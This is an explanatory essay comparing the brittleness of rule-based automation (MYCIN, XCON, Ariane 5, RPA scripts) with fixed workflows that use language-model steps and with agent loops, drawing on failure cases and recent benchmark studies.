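Most of this growth came from new functions rather than repairs. Of the roughly 350 rules that the program gained in the second half of 1980, about 250 let it do new things, such as plan the layout of a room, and about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. Later changes accommodated new products. Polit thought that upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system nobody updates will quickly become obsolete.

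XCON is evidence for both sides. McDermott found that new rules could be added with almost no change to the old ones, even to meet demands nobody had planned for, which counts against McCarthy's charge that such programs are hard to extend. Seven years later, Soloway and colleagues found that the program performed satisfactorily but was getting harder and harder to change, which was why DEC was rewriting it in a new language. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, had recommended direct programming in Lisp, the method behind the early expert systems, for small knowledge bases that did not change often. XCON's knowledge base was large and changed often. DEC could tolerate the program's brittleness because it paid a staff, twelve people in the first year, to keep extending it to handle new kinds of input.

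### Holland's diagnosis

John Holland, a computer scientist who studied how systems adapt, argued in a 1986 book chapter that no amount of this work would solve the underlying problem. According to You On AI's *Escaping Brittleness*, an online summary of the chapter, Holland thought expert systems were brittle because their hand-coded rules could not recombine to deal with a new situation. A programmer who writes a separate rule for each situation has to foresee every situation. A program with smaller building blocks could instead handle a new situation by combining them in a new way.

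Holland proposed systems in which many simple rules are active at once and the program learns which ones to keep. To do this, the program must determine which of the active rules contributed to a good result. It must also generate promising new rules, for example by combining parts of successful ones.

This diagnosis fits R1 well, since many of its special cases were variations on familiar combinations of cabinets, cables and controllers. It fits MYCIN's cholera error less well. A program can recombine only the parts it has, and MYCIN had no part that represented dehydration or death. McCarthy's explanation, that such programs lack the everyday knowledge any adult has, fits that error better. Neither explanation covers Ariane 5, whose software correctly handled everything its designers had described until the conditions it ran in changed.

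### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Lions (1996) chaired the independent inquiry board and set out its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*. The rocket measured its position and movement with two inertial reference systems, each with its own computer. One was active and the other ran as a backup with identical hardware and software. Their design, and in particular the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked.

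The board reconstructed the failure from data sent during the flight, the memory of both units, which searchers had recovered from the swamp and savanna around the launch site, and simulations:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. This pushed up a value called horizontal bias, which a routine in each unit calculated from the sensed motion.
2. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, the backup unit tried to convert that value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. A signed 16-bit number cannot exceed 32,767, and the value was too large.
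3. The conversion raised an error. As its specification required, the backup unit reported a failure, stored a record of it and shut down its processor.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
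6. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The routine that failed aligned the sensors before launch and had no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it keep running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late pause in the countdown would not force them to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably to avoid needless changes to working software.

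The engineers had also foreseen this type of error. They had analysed the conversions and found seven variables that could cause it, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each had a physical limit or a large margin of safety. The reasoning was right for Ariane 4's path, and no Ariane 4 flight with this type of unit had failed in this way. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the specification for the units.

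The backup could not help, because two copies of the same program make the same mistake when they receive the same input. The designers had expected random hardware failures, and a second copy protects well against those because two machines seldom fail at the same moment. Likewise, when a language model consistently misreads a document, agreement between repeated runs gives false reassurance.

Each reference unit detected its error and stopped, as a cautious designer might want, but the main computer could not recognise a fault message and steered by it as if it were flight data. Stopping was also a poor response 30 seconds into a flight, with nobody to take over. The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate.

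*The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) reanalyses the loss as a case study in systems engineering, which seems the right level of analysis. The conversion instruction did what its programmers intended. The mistake was reusing it on a rocket for which the assumption behind it was false, and only people who knew both the code and the new flight path could have spotted that.

### How an RPA script loses its place

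RPA scripts, which open windows, type into fields and click buttons as a clerk would, depend more obviously on the outside world. Companies mostly use them on software that other programs can't easily connect to. A script has to find a button before it can click it, and there are three common ways to do this.

The crudest way to locate a button is by a pair of coordinates, such as 400 pixels from the left edge of the window and 220 from the top. This fails if the button moves or the display size changes. Image matching stores a small picture of the button and searches the screen for it, so it still works if the button moves but may fail if a designer changes the colour or the icon.

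The most common way to identify an element of a program's interface is a *selector*, which describes the element's place in the interface's structure. Windows contain forms, forms contain tables, and tables contain rows and cells, and each of these may have a type, a name and an internal identifier. A selector might specify the third cell in the second row of the first table in the window titled "Supplier Payments". For web pages, programmers often write selectors in a notation called XPath.

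A selector works as long as the screen's underlying structure stays the same, but the people who maintain the software have no reason to preserve it. They design the screen for human readers, who can find the amount due by its label even if it has moved. They may rename an identifier or wrap a table in another table without changing anything a reader would notice. How much a screen's appearance changes is therefore a poor guide to whether a script will break.

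The script may then fail in two ways. If no element matches the selector, the script usually waits, then stops with an error. If a different element matches, it continues with that element. For example, if a new tax column appears to the left of the total, the third cell now holds the tax, and the script copies the tax into the payment form.

Programmers can reduce either visible or invisible failures but cannot easily avoid both. A strict selector, which lists many attributes, stops matching after small changes, so it fails often and visibly. A loose one, which lists few attributes or allows any value for some of them, survives more changes but is more likely to match the wrong element. Someone tired of repairing a script after every software update will be tempted to loosen its selectors, which reduces visible failures but may increase invisible ones.

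A script can fail because the screen has changed, a pop-up message covers the window, or a page loads too slowly. If the software starts using a comma as the decimal mark, a script that expects a point may read £1,200 as £1.20. When several scripts use the same screen, a single update can break them all at once.

### Three mechanisms

These cases sort into three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Cases |
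|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | The input lies outside everything that the rules mention | A new bacterium in MYCIN; a button that an RPA script cannot find; an arrangement of parts that R1 had no rule for |
| The wrong rule applies | The input meets a rule's conditions but differs in a way that the conditions do not mention | Cholera in MYCIN; a tax column that now fits an RPA selector |
| An unstated assumption stops holding | The rules depend on a fact about their surroundings that nobody wrote into them, and the fact changes | Horizontal speed on Ariane 5; the treatment of incomplete orders in DEC's factories |

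DEC's trouble with incomplete orders was a milder version of what happened to Ariane. R1 added the missing parts to every incomplete order, about 20% of the total, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the program less useful. The factory assembled what it could from the parts on the order while asking the customer about the rest, so its technicians could not build from R1's diagrams. R1 worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed, without checking, that a factory would want a complete machine. R1's developers changed the program to configure incomplete orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

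The mechanisms overlap. MYCIN's rules arguably rested on an unstated assumption that the patient would survive the course of treatment, and a missing rule in R1 could let a general rule fire in its place. But the distinction is useful because a program can detect some mechanisms more easily than others.

A program can easily detect that no rule applies, provided its designers treat this as a warning. R1's designers treated it as a sign that the work was done. A program cannot detect on its own that the wrong rule has applied, because the input has met the conditions it would check. Someone has to compare the result with a separate source, as a physician would compare MYCIN's advice with the state of the patient. An unstated assumption is harder to find than either of these problems, but easy to test once somebody writes it down. After Ariane 5 failed, simulations with its real flight path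 reproduced the failure, and the board concluded that a similar test beforehand would have exposed it.

Ariane 5 also complicates the claim that known steps do not reveal failures. Its engineers knew that the conversion could overflow, but chose not to guard against it because they were wrong about how large one number could get. A defender of fixed workflows could fairly say that reading the code had revealed the possible failure and that people then made a bad decision. But to decide well, the engineers also needed to know which values the rocket would produce, and they could not learn that from the code alone.

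### What the record leaves out

Nobody collected these cases to measure how often rule-based automation failed. Inquiry boards investigate rockets that explode, so the record favors failures. The same alignment software flew on Ariane 4 without this failure, so a count of launches would make it look reliable, but lists of famous software disasters regularly include it. McCarthy chose his cholera example to expose a limit, so it shows that the limit existed but not how often a physician would have run into it.

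The published evidence also favors successes. McDermott and Polit each wrote about a successful program that they or their employer had built, while companies that quietly abandoned an expert system had less reason to publish its error rates. The literature therefore covers spectacular failures and celebrated successes, with little in between. The evidence on RPA is worse. Many of the failure rates in circulation come from vendors and consultancies and are hard to trace, and they tend to count abandoned projects rather than the more relevant number of cases a script got wrong. Experiments that compare RPA with language-model agents supply some direct counts.

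Even the good figures do not measure how reliable a system is on the inputs it actually receives. MYCIN's 65% comes from ten cases that a physician picked for their difficulty and variety. Yu and colleagues explained that consecutive admissions might have given a narrower range of cases and an easier test. That is a good reason for their choice, but it means the percentage does not measure performance on a hospital's usual mix of patients. They also say that several hundred further cases confirmed the program's competence, but they give no score for those cases.

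The most useful numbers are for XCON. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, lecture notes that cite no source for their figures, says the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy. If that is right, XCON got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong, and it had improved a great deal since 1980. Fixed rules that people constantly revised would then have been right far more often than the stories about brittle expert systems suggest.

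R1 could have had a high overall success rate and still been severely brittle, however, if novel orders were rare. Testing this would require knowing what share of orders were novel and how accurate the program was on those alone. The closest figure is McDermott's. Missing rules accounted for about a fifth of the problem reports in 1980, or roughly 8% of orders. The share of novel orders in the program's first year was at least that high, because the figure leaves out novel orders that R1 happened to get right and those whose errors nobody reported.

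The argument for fixed workflows rests on the inference that if the steps are known, the failures are known too. One well-documented exception is enough to refute that inference, and the cholera case and R1's missing rules are both exceptions. The old cases can't show that fixed steps make a system less reliable than the alternative, because that would take failure rates for both designs on the same inputs. The MYCIN study comes closer, because it tested people and a program on the same cases. The nine human sets of prescriptions missed a treatable organism seven times in 90, while MYCIN's ten missed none. But those were planned inputs, and nobody ran the same trial on patients with cholera.

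## Do language-model steps make a fixed workflow less brittle?

In MYCIN, R1 and RPA scripts, rules did all the reading and deciding. In the invoice workflow, the classify and extract steps are model calls, and a model can read a document that no rule describes. This is a strong reply to the brittleness objection for familiar documents in unfamiliar forms. It doesn't work for documents that need steps the workflow lacks, and on those a model step may fail less visibly than a rule would.

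### New layouts and new wording

The extract step relies on a description of the amount, such as "the total the customer has to pay", where a script relies on its position on the page. A model can match that description to "Amount due", "Balance payable" or a Spanish equivalent, wherever it appears. This means designers don't need a rule for each supplier, date format or decimal mark. Similarly, a router that reads customers' messages doesn't need a list of every way to ask for a refund.

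Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,400 synthetic Spanish electricity bills in six layouts based on those of real suppliers. Earlier researchers had trained conventional machine-learning programs on the same collection. The best of these had a precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) of 91.86% on layouts it had seen in training and 67.20% on new ones. Gómez and Sánchez instead put three example bills, each in a different layout, into the prompt and tested two general-purpose models on the other three layouts. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 97.61% and Mistral-small 96.11% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of fields found. The two studies used different measures and different new layouts, so the comparison is rough, but even a perfect score on familiar layouts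 would be less than 4 points higher than either model's score, whereas the earlier program dropped by about 25 points. Both models are now old, and current ones should do better.

Without examples in the prompt, scores were more than 19 points below the best, so the flexibility came partly from examples that somebody had chosen. The bills were also all the same kind of document, each with a customer, a consumption figure and a total, and only the layout was new. Model steps therefore mostly reduce one of the three kinds of failure in rule-based automation, the kind where no rule applies.

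### A credit note that looks like an invoice

A credit note cancels all or part of an earlier invoice, so the supplier owes the buyer money. It can look much like an invoice. OpenPeppol's *Peppol International (PINT) model for Billing*, the specification for a network on which companies exchange electronic invoices, gives a credit note's totals the same sign as those of the invoice it cancels. A document type code, 381 instead of 380, indicates that the buyer should book the amounts in reverse.

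Suppliers can also send a credit as an ordinary invoice, with the code 380 and negative amounts. *Credit note in UBL*, a guide from the e-invoicing company eConnect, warns that if the sender accidentally leaves the amounts positive, the buyer's software can't process the document as a credit. The supplier and the buyer keep their usual roles in both formats, so their names don't show whether a document is a credit either.

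Suppose a supplier makes that mistake. The company paid £1,200 for an order, sent the goods back and now receives a PDF for £1,200, headed "Invoice" and in the supplier's usual layout. It has a new number, the old order number and no payment date. Only a reference to the earlier invoice and a line of small print, "Credit for returned goods", show that it is a credit note. The designers provided for credit notes, but not for one that looks like an invoice.

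The classify step has a fair chance of recognizing a credit note that is identified only in the small print, because the model reads the whole page. A rule that looked for "credit note" in the heading would miss it. But the model has to return one of four labels: invoice, credit note, payment reminder or something else. If it returns "invoice", the code that reads the label receives the same word whether the model's choice was nearly certain or almost a tie.

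A label for documents that fit nowhere does help. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a system that sorts texts into categories and gives its classifier an "Out of scope" option. The paper reports that, on a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the classifier gave this label to 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests and to only 96 of the 4,500 that did belong to a category. So a router need not force every stray input into a wrong category if it has such a label. The workflow's "something else" label would probably catch a delivery note. This credit note is harder to catch, because a reader who overlooks the small print has no reason to think anything is odd. Suppose the model overlooks it and answers "invoice".

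### A required field with no true value

The extract step has to return a supplier, an invoice number, an order number and an amount due. Nothing is due on this document, but the form has no way to show that or who owes whom. The step will most likely return the £1,200 next to the word "total" as the amount due. The code then confirms that all four fields are present and correctly formatted.

Required fields in a form push models to answer even when the input doesn't contain the answer. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked thirteen models questions that the input could not answer, and varied only the format of the reply. In one case, the models saw a social-media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and were asked how people had reacted. In free text, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to complete a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in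 all 40 trials. Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction every time they had to complete the form.

Adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value helped only some models. GPT-5.5 used it every time and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always, but the nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. An instruction not to infer sentiment had no effect on four of the six models that received it. The type of field also mattered. For a support call with no transcript, GPT-5.5 picked a customer mood from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never made up a quotation and instead wrote in the text field that none was available. An amount field accepts only a number, so a model can't write such a note there.

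Some models behaved more like a strict rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to complete the form about the post in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, which would crash a program that expected a form. That crash is the better outcome for a payment system. Usman's inputs were synthetic, and all four commercial models filled every field correctly when the call did have a transcript. The experiment measures what models do when the form and the facts conflict, but not how often that happens in a company's mailbox.

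The £1,200 is harder to catch than an invented value because it is on the page. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, studied a similar problem by asking eight open-weight models to extract lists, such as the requests in an email, from 558 real documents. When the form required more entries than the document contained, 55.4% of the lists were too long, against 34.5% when it set no minimum. The models mostly filled the gap with real text, such as an email's sign-off, and about half of the additions passed a check that each entry occurs in the source. A common repair, sending the validation error back to the model and asking again, raised the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0% for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

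### What the matching step does not receive

The match step is ordinary code that receives four values, but not the small print or the reference to the earlier invoice in the PDF. The database holds an order from this supplier for £1,200, so the values match. If the company had returned only a quarter of the goods, the credit would have been for £300, and the mismatch would have sent the document to a clerk. Whether this misreading causes a loud or a silent failure depends on how much the company returned.

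*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy such a handover can lose. The study split maths problems across fixed sequences of model calls, in which each call saw either only the previous call's output or that output plus the original problem. Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems when each call saw only the previous output, 55.5% when it also saw the original problem, and 79.5% when a single call did the whole job. The 40.5-point gap between the first two results was the largest in the study's main set of comparisons, but 17 of the 20 models that ran this sequence on these problems did worse by a statistically detectable amount when calls didn't see the original problem.

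Much of the loss arose because one call was asked only to list the quantities in a problem, so later calls received the numbers without the connections between them. In a three-step sequence, also asking that call to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The extract step has the same defect, since it passes on £1,200 but not who owes it. Bu and colleagues tested only maths problems and open-weight models of up to 24 billion parameters. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but a later call still can't use a fact that an earlier call left out.

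A check at the end of a workflow does little if it, like the earlier steps, has no access to the source. In the financial-analysis pipeline of *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), 60.7% of false claims survived with no check, and 58.4% survived with a final check.

Splitting a job into smaller steps can be a sound choice. Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, used models to generate IT workflows and replaced one large call with three smaller ones that worked from a shared plan. The share of results with a valid structure rose from 31.5–82.8%, depending on the model, to 74.1–97.8%. They also gave the new version more reference material, so the gain may not be due to the split alone, and they warn that a workflow with a valid structure may not do what the user wanted.

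The pay step sends £1,200 to the account on file. Using the account on file stops a fraudster from redirecting a payment, but it doesn't prevent this error, because the supplier should have returned £1,200 to the company. The supplier now holds £2,400 of the company's money.

A clerk with doubts would open the earlier invoice or call the supplier. The workflow can do neither, because its later steps have no way to reopen the document or contact the supplier. Vinay notes that a model given an ambiguous prompt tends to settle on one reading without asking for clarification. If the model in this workflow did ask, it would get no answer, because the code expects a label or a number at that point. A designer can add a way to handle questions, but has to foresee the need for it.

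A stricter rule might have done better, because a script that required a payment date would have found none and stopped. Rules don't always stop, though. A loose selector copies whatever it matches, and R1 treated a missing rule as a finished task. Models sometimes refuse to answer, as Haiku did, but a model call nearly always returns something plausible, and a format check will usually pass it. In the earlier example of 10,000 invoices, model steps could raise the workflow's accuracy on novel invoices well above 5%, which would shrink the agent loop's lead. They might also raise the average cost of the remaining errors, because fewer errors would reach a clerk.

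### Identical prompts, different replies

A faulty script at least makes the same mistake each time it gets the same input, but a language-model step may not, even when its builder has tried to remove randomness. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the program running it normally picks one at random, favouring high scores. At temperature zero the program always picks the token with the highest score, so identical prompts should produce identical replies, but in practice they often don't.

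Even when a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different text because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A model computes its scores with a vast number of additions. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of those additions. The scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. This affects the text only when the two best tokens have almost the same score. Rounding can then reverse their order, and every later token builds on the changed text.

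This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines. A model that processes exactly the same batch twice gives exactly the same results, which counts against the earlier explanation that the unpredictable timing of parallel processors was to blame. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds with this change, compared with 26 normally.

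Output can also vary because servers store calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which again alters the order of addition. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse with one request at a time to exclude the effect of batches. On 80 tool-use tasks, reuse changed the output of the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 37.4% of cases, and in 82.5% with its weights compressed to four bits. Without reuse, repeated runs always gave identical output. In a separate test on maths problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

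Builders may not notice any of this. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the test suites people use to catch regressions rely on temperature zero giving repeatable output. Some models don't let builders control the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects requests that set it for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it.

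The invoice workflow will usually read a clearly printed total the same way each time, because one reading is clearly more likely than the others. The label for the credit note could well be a near tie between two labels, so the workflow might pay the document on a busy morning and send an identical copy to a clerk that evening, following its code exactly both times. An engineer who reran the workflow to find the fault might not reproduce it.

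### Error handling in 6,003 published workflows

The harm a wrong value does depends partly on what builders place after the model call. The n8n platform stores each template as a file that lists its steps, their settings and the links between them. Tang and colleagues wrote a program to analyse these files without running the workflows. They first looked for six error-handling features that the platform offers, and found at least one in 1,829 of the 6,003 templates, or about 30%.

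A retry setting on a database step is weak evidence of how a builder deals with a model's mistakes. The program therefore followed the links backwards from each error-handling feature until it reached a model call, a tool or another error handler, and counted the feature only if it reached a model call first. By that test, 684 templates, or 11%, had error handling that could plausibly respond to a model's output.

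The 1,829 templates had error handling in 5,383 places, some of which used more than one feature:

| Feature | What it does | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Error control | Continues, or takes a separate branch, after a step fails | 2,608 |
| Retry on fail | Runs the failed step again | 1,854 |
| Always output data | Makes a step pass something on even when it has produced nothing | 1,575 |
| Stop and error | Ends the run with an error | 111 |
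| Error trigger | Starts another workflow when a run fails | 100 |
| Sub-workflow error output | Handles a failure in a workflow that runs as a single step | 31 |

The "always output data" setting can turn a visible failure into a silent one. If a search for an order finds nothing, the next step receives an empty record and runs anyway. This is useful if the next step checks for an empty record but dangerous if it doesn't. Builders used this setting 14 times as often as the one that stops the run, but that count includes both cases. All six features respond to problems that the software can detect, such as a failed request or a missing reply. A credit note mislabeled "invoice" could pass through any of them because it causes no such problem.

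A person might catch it, but only 167 templates (2.78%) require a person's approval. That share may be too high, because Tang and colleagues included any template in which one path to an action passed through a person, even if other paths did not. It could also be too low, because their program could find only approvals that the file makes explicit, so it would miss someone who reads saved drafts before sending them. A further 2,509 templates (41.8%) have some code between the model and the action, but a step that only tidies the reply is enough to count. One template that Tang and colleagues examined closely has much fuller control. It asks a person for approval through Slack or email and has separate paths for yes, no and no reply, and the no-reply path goes to a manager.

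The templates are public examples, and not all of them are fixed workflows, since planning or multi-step tool use was the main task in 999. Nobody ran the workflows, so the study can't show how often a model's output was wrong or whether the error handling caught it.

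## Which does better when both are given the same work?

Tang and colleagues counted error handlers without running any workflows, but five other teams have given the same work to a fixed design and an agent loop. The fixed design was usually more accurate and usually cheaper. However, the builders had prepared for nearly all the kinds of work tested, and most of the loops ran on small or old models.

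### Scripts and agents on the same screens

A breast specialist in southern Brazil used to download her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports by hand from a laboratory's web portal. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that automated the job. One was an RPA script in which programmers had specified every click. The other was an agent that read the page and chose each action, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap Google model from 2025. Both had to find each patient, download the relevant reports from 2024 and 2025, and leave out duplicates and pre-operative letters, which have similar titles.

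The researchers ran both systems on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. They counted the choice to download or skip each exam listed in the portal as one decision, which gave 456 decisions per system.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 456 | 451 (98.90%) | 440 (96.49%) |
| Wanted reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
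| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent took about 13 times as long as the script and cost about six times as much. Its accuracy also varied more, changing by 3.51 percentage points between the two rounds, against 0.44 for the script. Those percentages imply that the agent made 12 errors in the first round and 4 in the second, while the script made 3 in one round and 2 in the other. In the second round, then, the two systems were only one or two errors apart out of 228 decisions. All five missed reports came from the agent's first round, and the researchers do not know why.

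The portal displays reports in frames, which are pages within a page, and the script chose the largest frame it could find. It went wrong when this was the wrong frame or when the script read a frame that had not finished loading. A loose selector causes the same kind of mistake. The programmers found the error in the logs and corrected the rule, and it did not recur in later tests.

The agent had less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. Ordinary code went through the list of patients, filtered the exams by date and keyword, checked each document and saved the file. The prompt gave the model a sequence of steps, so the model mostly navigated the portal. Schulz and colleagues also report that both systems collected every expected report for all 65 patients registered with the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the agent's five missed reports.

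In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) compared scripts they wrote in UiPath, a widely used RPA product, with Anthropic's computer-use tool, which let Claude Sonnet 4 look at screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. Both did the same three exercises from a website where RPA developers practise.

| Task | Successful runs, script | Successful runs, agent | Time per run, script | Time per run, agent | Set-up, script | Set-up, agent |
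|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy employee records from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields move each round | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | not given | 40 min | not given |
| Watch a share price and report when it falls below $70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Copy details of four invoices into a file | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

The scripts succeeded in all 30 runs. The agent failed on the moving form, though this is weak evidence because the researchers tried it only once. Claude found the right fields even after they had moved, but the software around it froze after several actions. On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened a spreadsheet program it did not need, which usually led to failure. It succeeded in six of ten runs and the scripts in all ten, a difference that could still be due to chance by the usual statistical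 standard (*p* = 0.087).

The agent was much quicker to set up. The invoice script took 240 minutes, but that includes about an hour of learning to use text recognition and another hour of fixing a formatting mistake, and Průcha and colleagues timed one developer once. They say a developer following video tutorials would need about an hour, which is still four times as long as writing the agent's prompt. One run of the invoice task cost about $0.28 in model fees. They conclude that an agent could make sense for small jobs that seldom run, where a developer's time costs more than the model.

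Both studies compare agents with scripts that had no language model to interpret what they read. The fixed workflows that Anthropic and others recommend include language-model steps, so neither study compares them with an agent loop.

### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed workflows with an agent loop on 19 existing benchmarks. Over about six weeks, the team, mostly current or future master's students, wrote a fixed workflow in Python for each task. The workflows called ordinary functions and "pseudo-tools", which look like functions to the program but send a narrow question to a language model and return its answer. The agent loop had the same tools and followed ReAct, a common pattern in which the model writes down its reasoning before each tool call. As a baseline, the researchers also had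 the model answer the same prompt in a single call without tools.

All three designs used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025. The table orders the tasks from the workflow's largest lead to the loop's largest lead. Accuracy is the share of test cases each system got right, and costs are in dollars per 100 cases.

| Task | Workflow accuracy | Loop accuracy | Single-call accuracy | Workflow cost | Loop cost |
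|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer numerical questions about financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Work out US federal income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 3.49 |
| Track where objects are in a story | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Handle orders and results in a patient-record system | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Schedule appointments without clashes | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
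| Plan meetings around people's availability | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Assign people to teams | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| Work out airline baggage fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 2.40 |
| Solve murder mysteries | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.34 |
| Plan a trip to several cities | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| Compute medical scores from written criteria | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.29 |
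| Check basketball deals against league rules | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 2.95 |
| Compute medical scores from formulas | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Serve customers of an online shop | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 4.75 | 7.03 |
| Identify a shape from a text description | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 2.40 |
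| Solve arithmetic problems that refer to a table | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Work out a date from a description | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Answer questions about a small table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.56** | **0.47** | **0.70** | **1.66** |

The workflow was more accurate on 12 tasks and the loop on seven, and the loop cost more on all 19. Several leads were tiny. The loop led by one question out of 75 on the sports sentences and by two customers out of 54 in the online shop, while the workflow led by one case out of 46 on the basketball rules. The workflow's leads on the financial questions and income tax are far too large to be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues observed that the loops often called tools with badly formed or meaningless inputs, which a workflow avoids because a programmer has already written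 the call.

The loop did best on short puzzles, which a model can often solve without a prescribed method. On three tasks (the penguins, the shapes and the basketball rules), a single call beat both the workflow and the loop. Single calls with hand-tuned prompts averaged 0.56, the same as the loop. Many of these tasks did not need an agent, and some did not need a workflow either.

In a design between the two, the model wrote a complete program for each case and then ran it without seeing any results along the way. This design averaged 0.49, so the model seems to have gained something from seeing each result before choosing its next step.

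The comparison favours the workflows in one respect, because the students had refined them on practice cases, while the loop ran on a standard prompt that the software generated from each task's description. This isolates the value of the students' knowledge of each task, but it does not show how well a carefully tuned loop would perform. In a follow-up on eight of the tasks, with the loops running on the older DeepSeek-V3, a model read records of earlier runs, picked out recurring reasoning steps and turned them into new pseudo-tools. With these, the loop's average rose from 0.44 to 0.54, almost level with the hand-built workflows at 0.55, which suggests that better tools can close much of the gap. But the loop's cost rose to $11.17 per 100 cases, against $0.49 for the workflows, mostly because of a single task.

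### Repeated runs

In *FLOWSCOUT*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used software rather than a person to build the workflow. Their program starts from records of correctly solved requests, finds the order in which the solutions used their tools, and drafts a workflow that follows it. It then repeatedly edits the draft, runs each version on past requests and keeps the one that scores best. The researchers tested the workflows on 612 new requests about finance, sport, travel and weather. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer.

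The workflows averaged 0.738 and a ReAct loop 0.627. To test stability, the researchers ran each design ten times on 50 requests from each subject. For each request, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by their mean. On average it was 62% lower for the workflows. A higher mean lowers the coefficient even if the scores are just as spread out, but the difference in average scores would account for a reduction of only about 15%, so the workflows' scores also varied less from run to run.

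The workflows still varied somewhat, since model calls interpreted the requests, filled in the tools' inputs and wrote the replies. They were also slower than the loop, taking 22.8 seconds per request against 11.4, because they included extra model calls to plan and check. All these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

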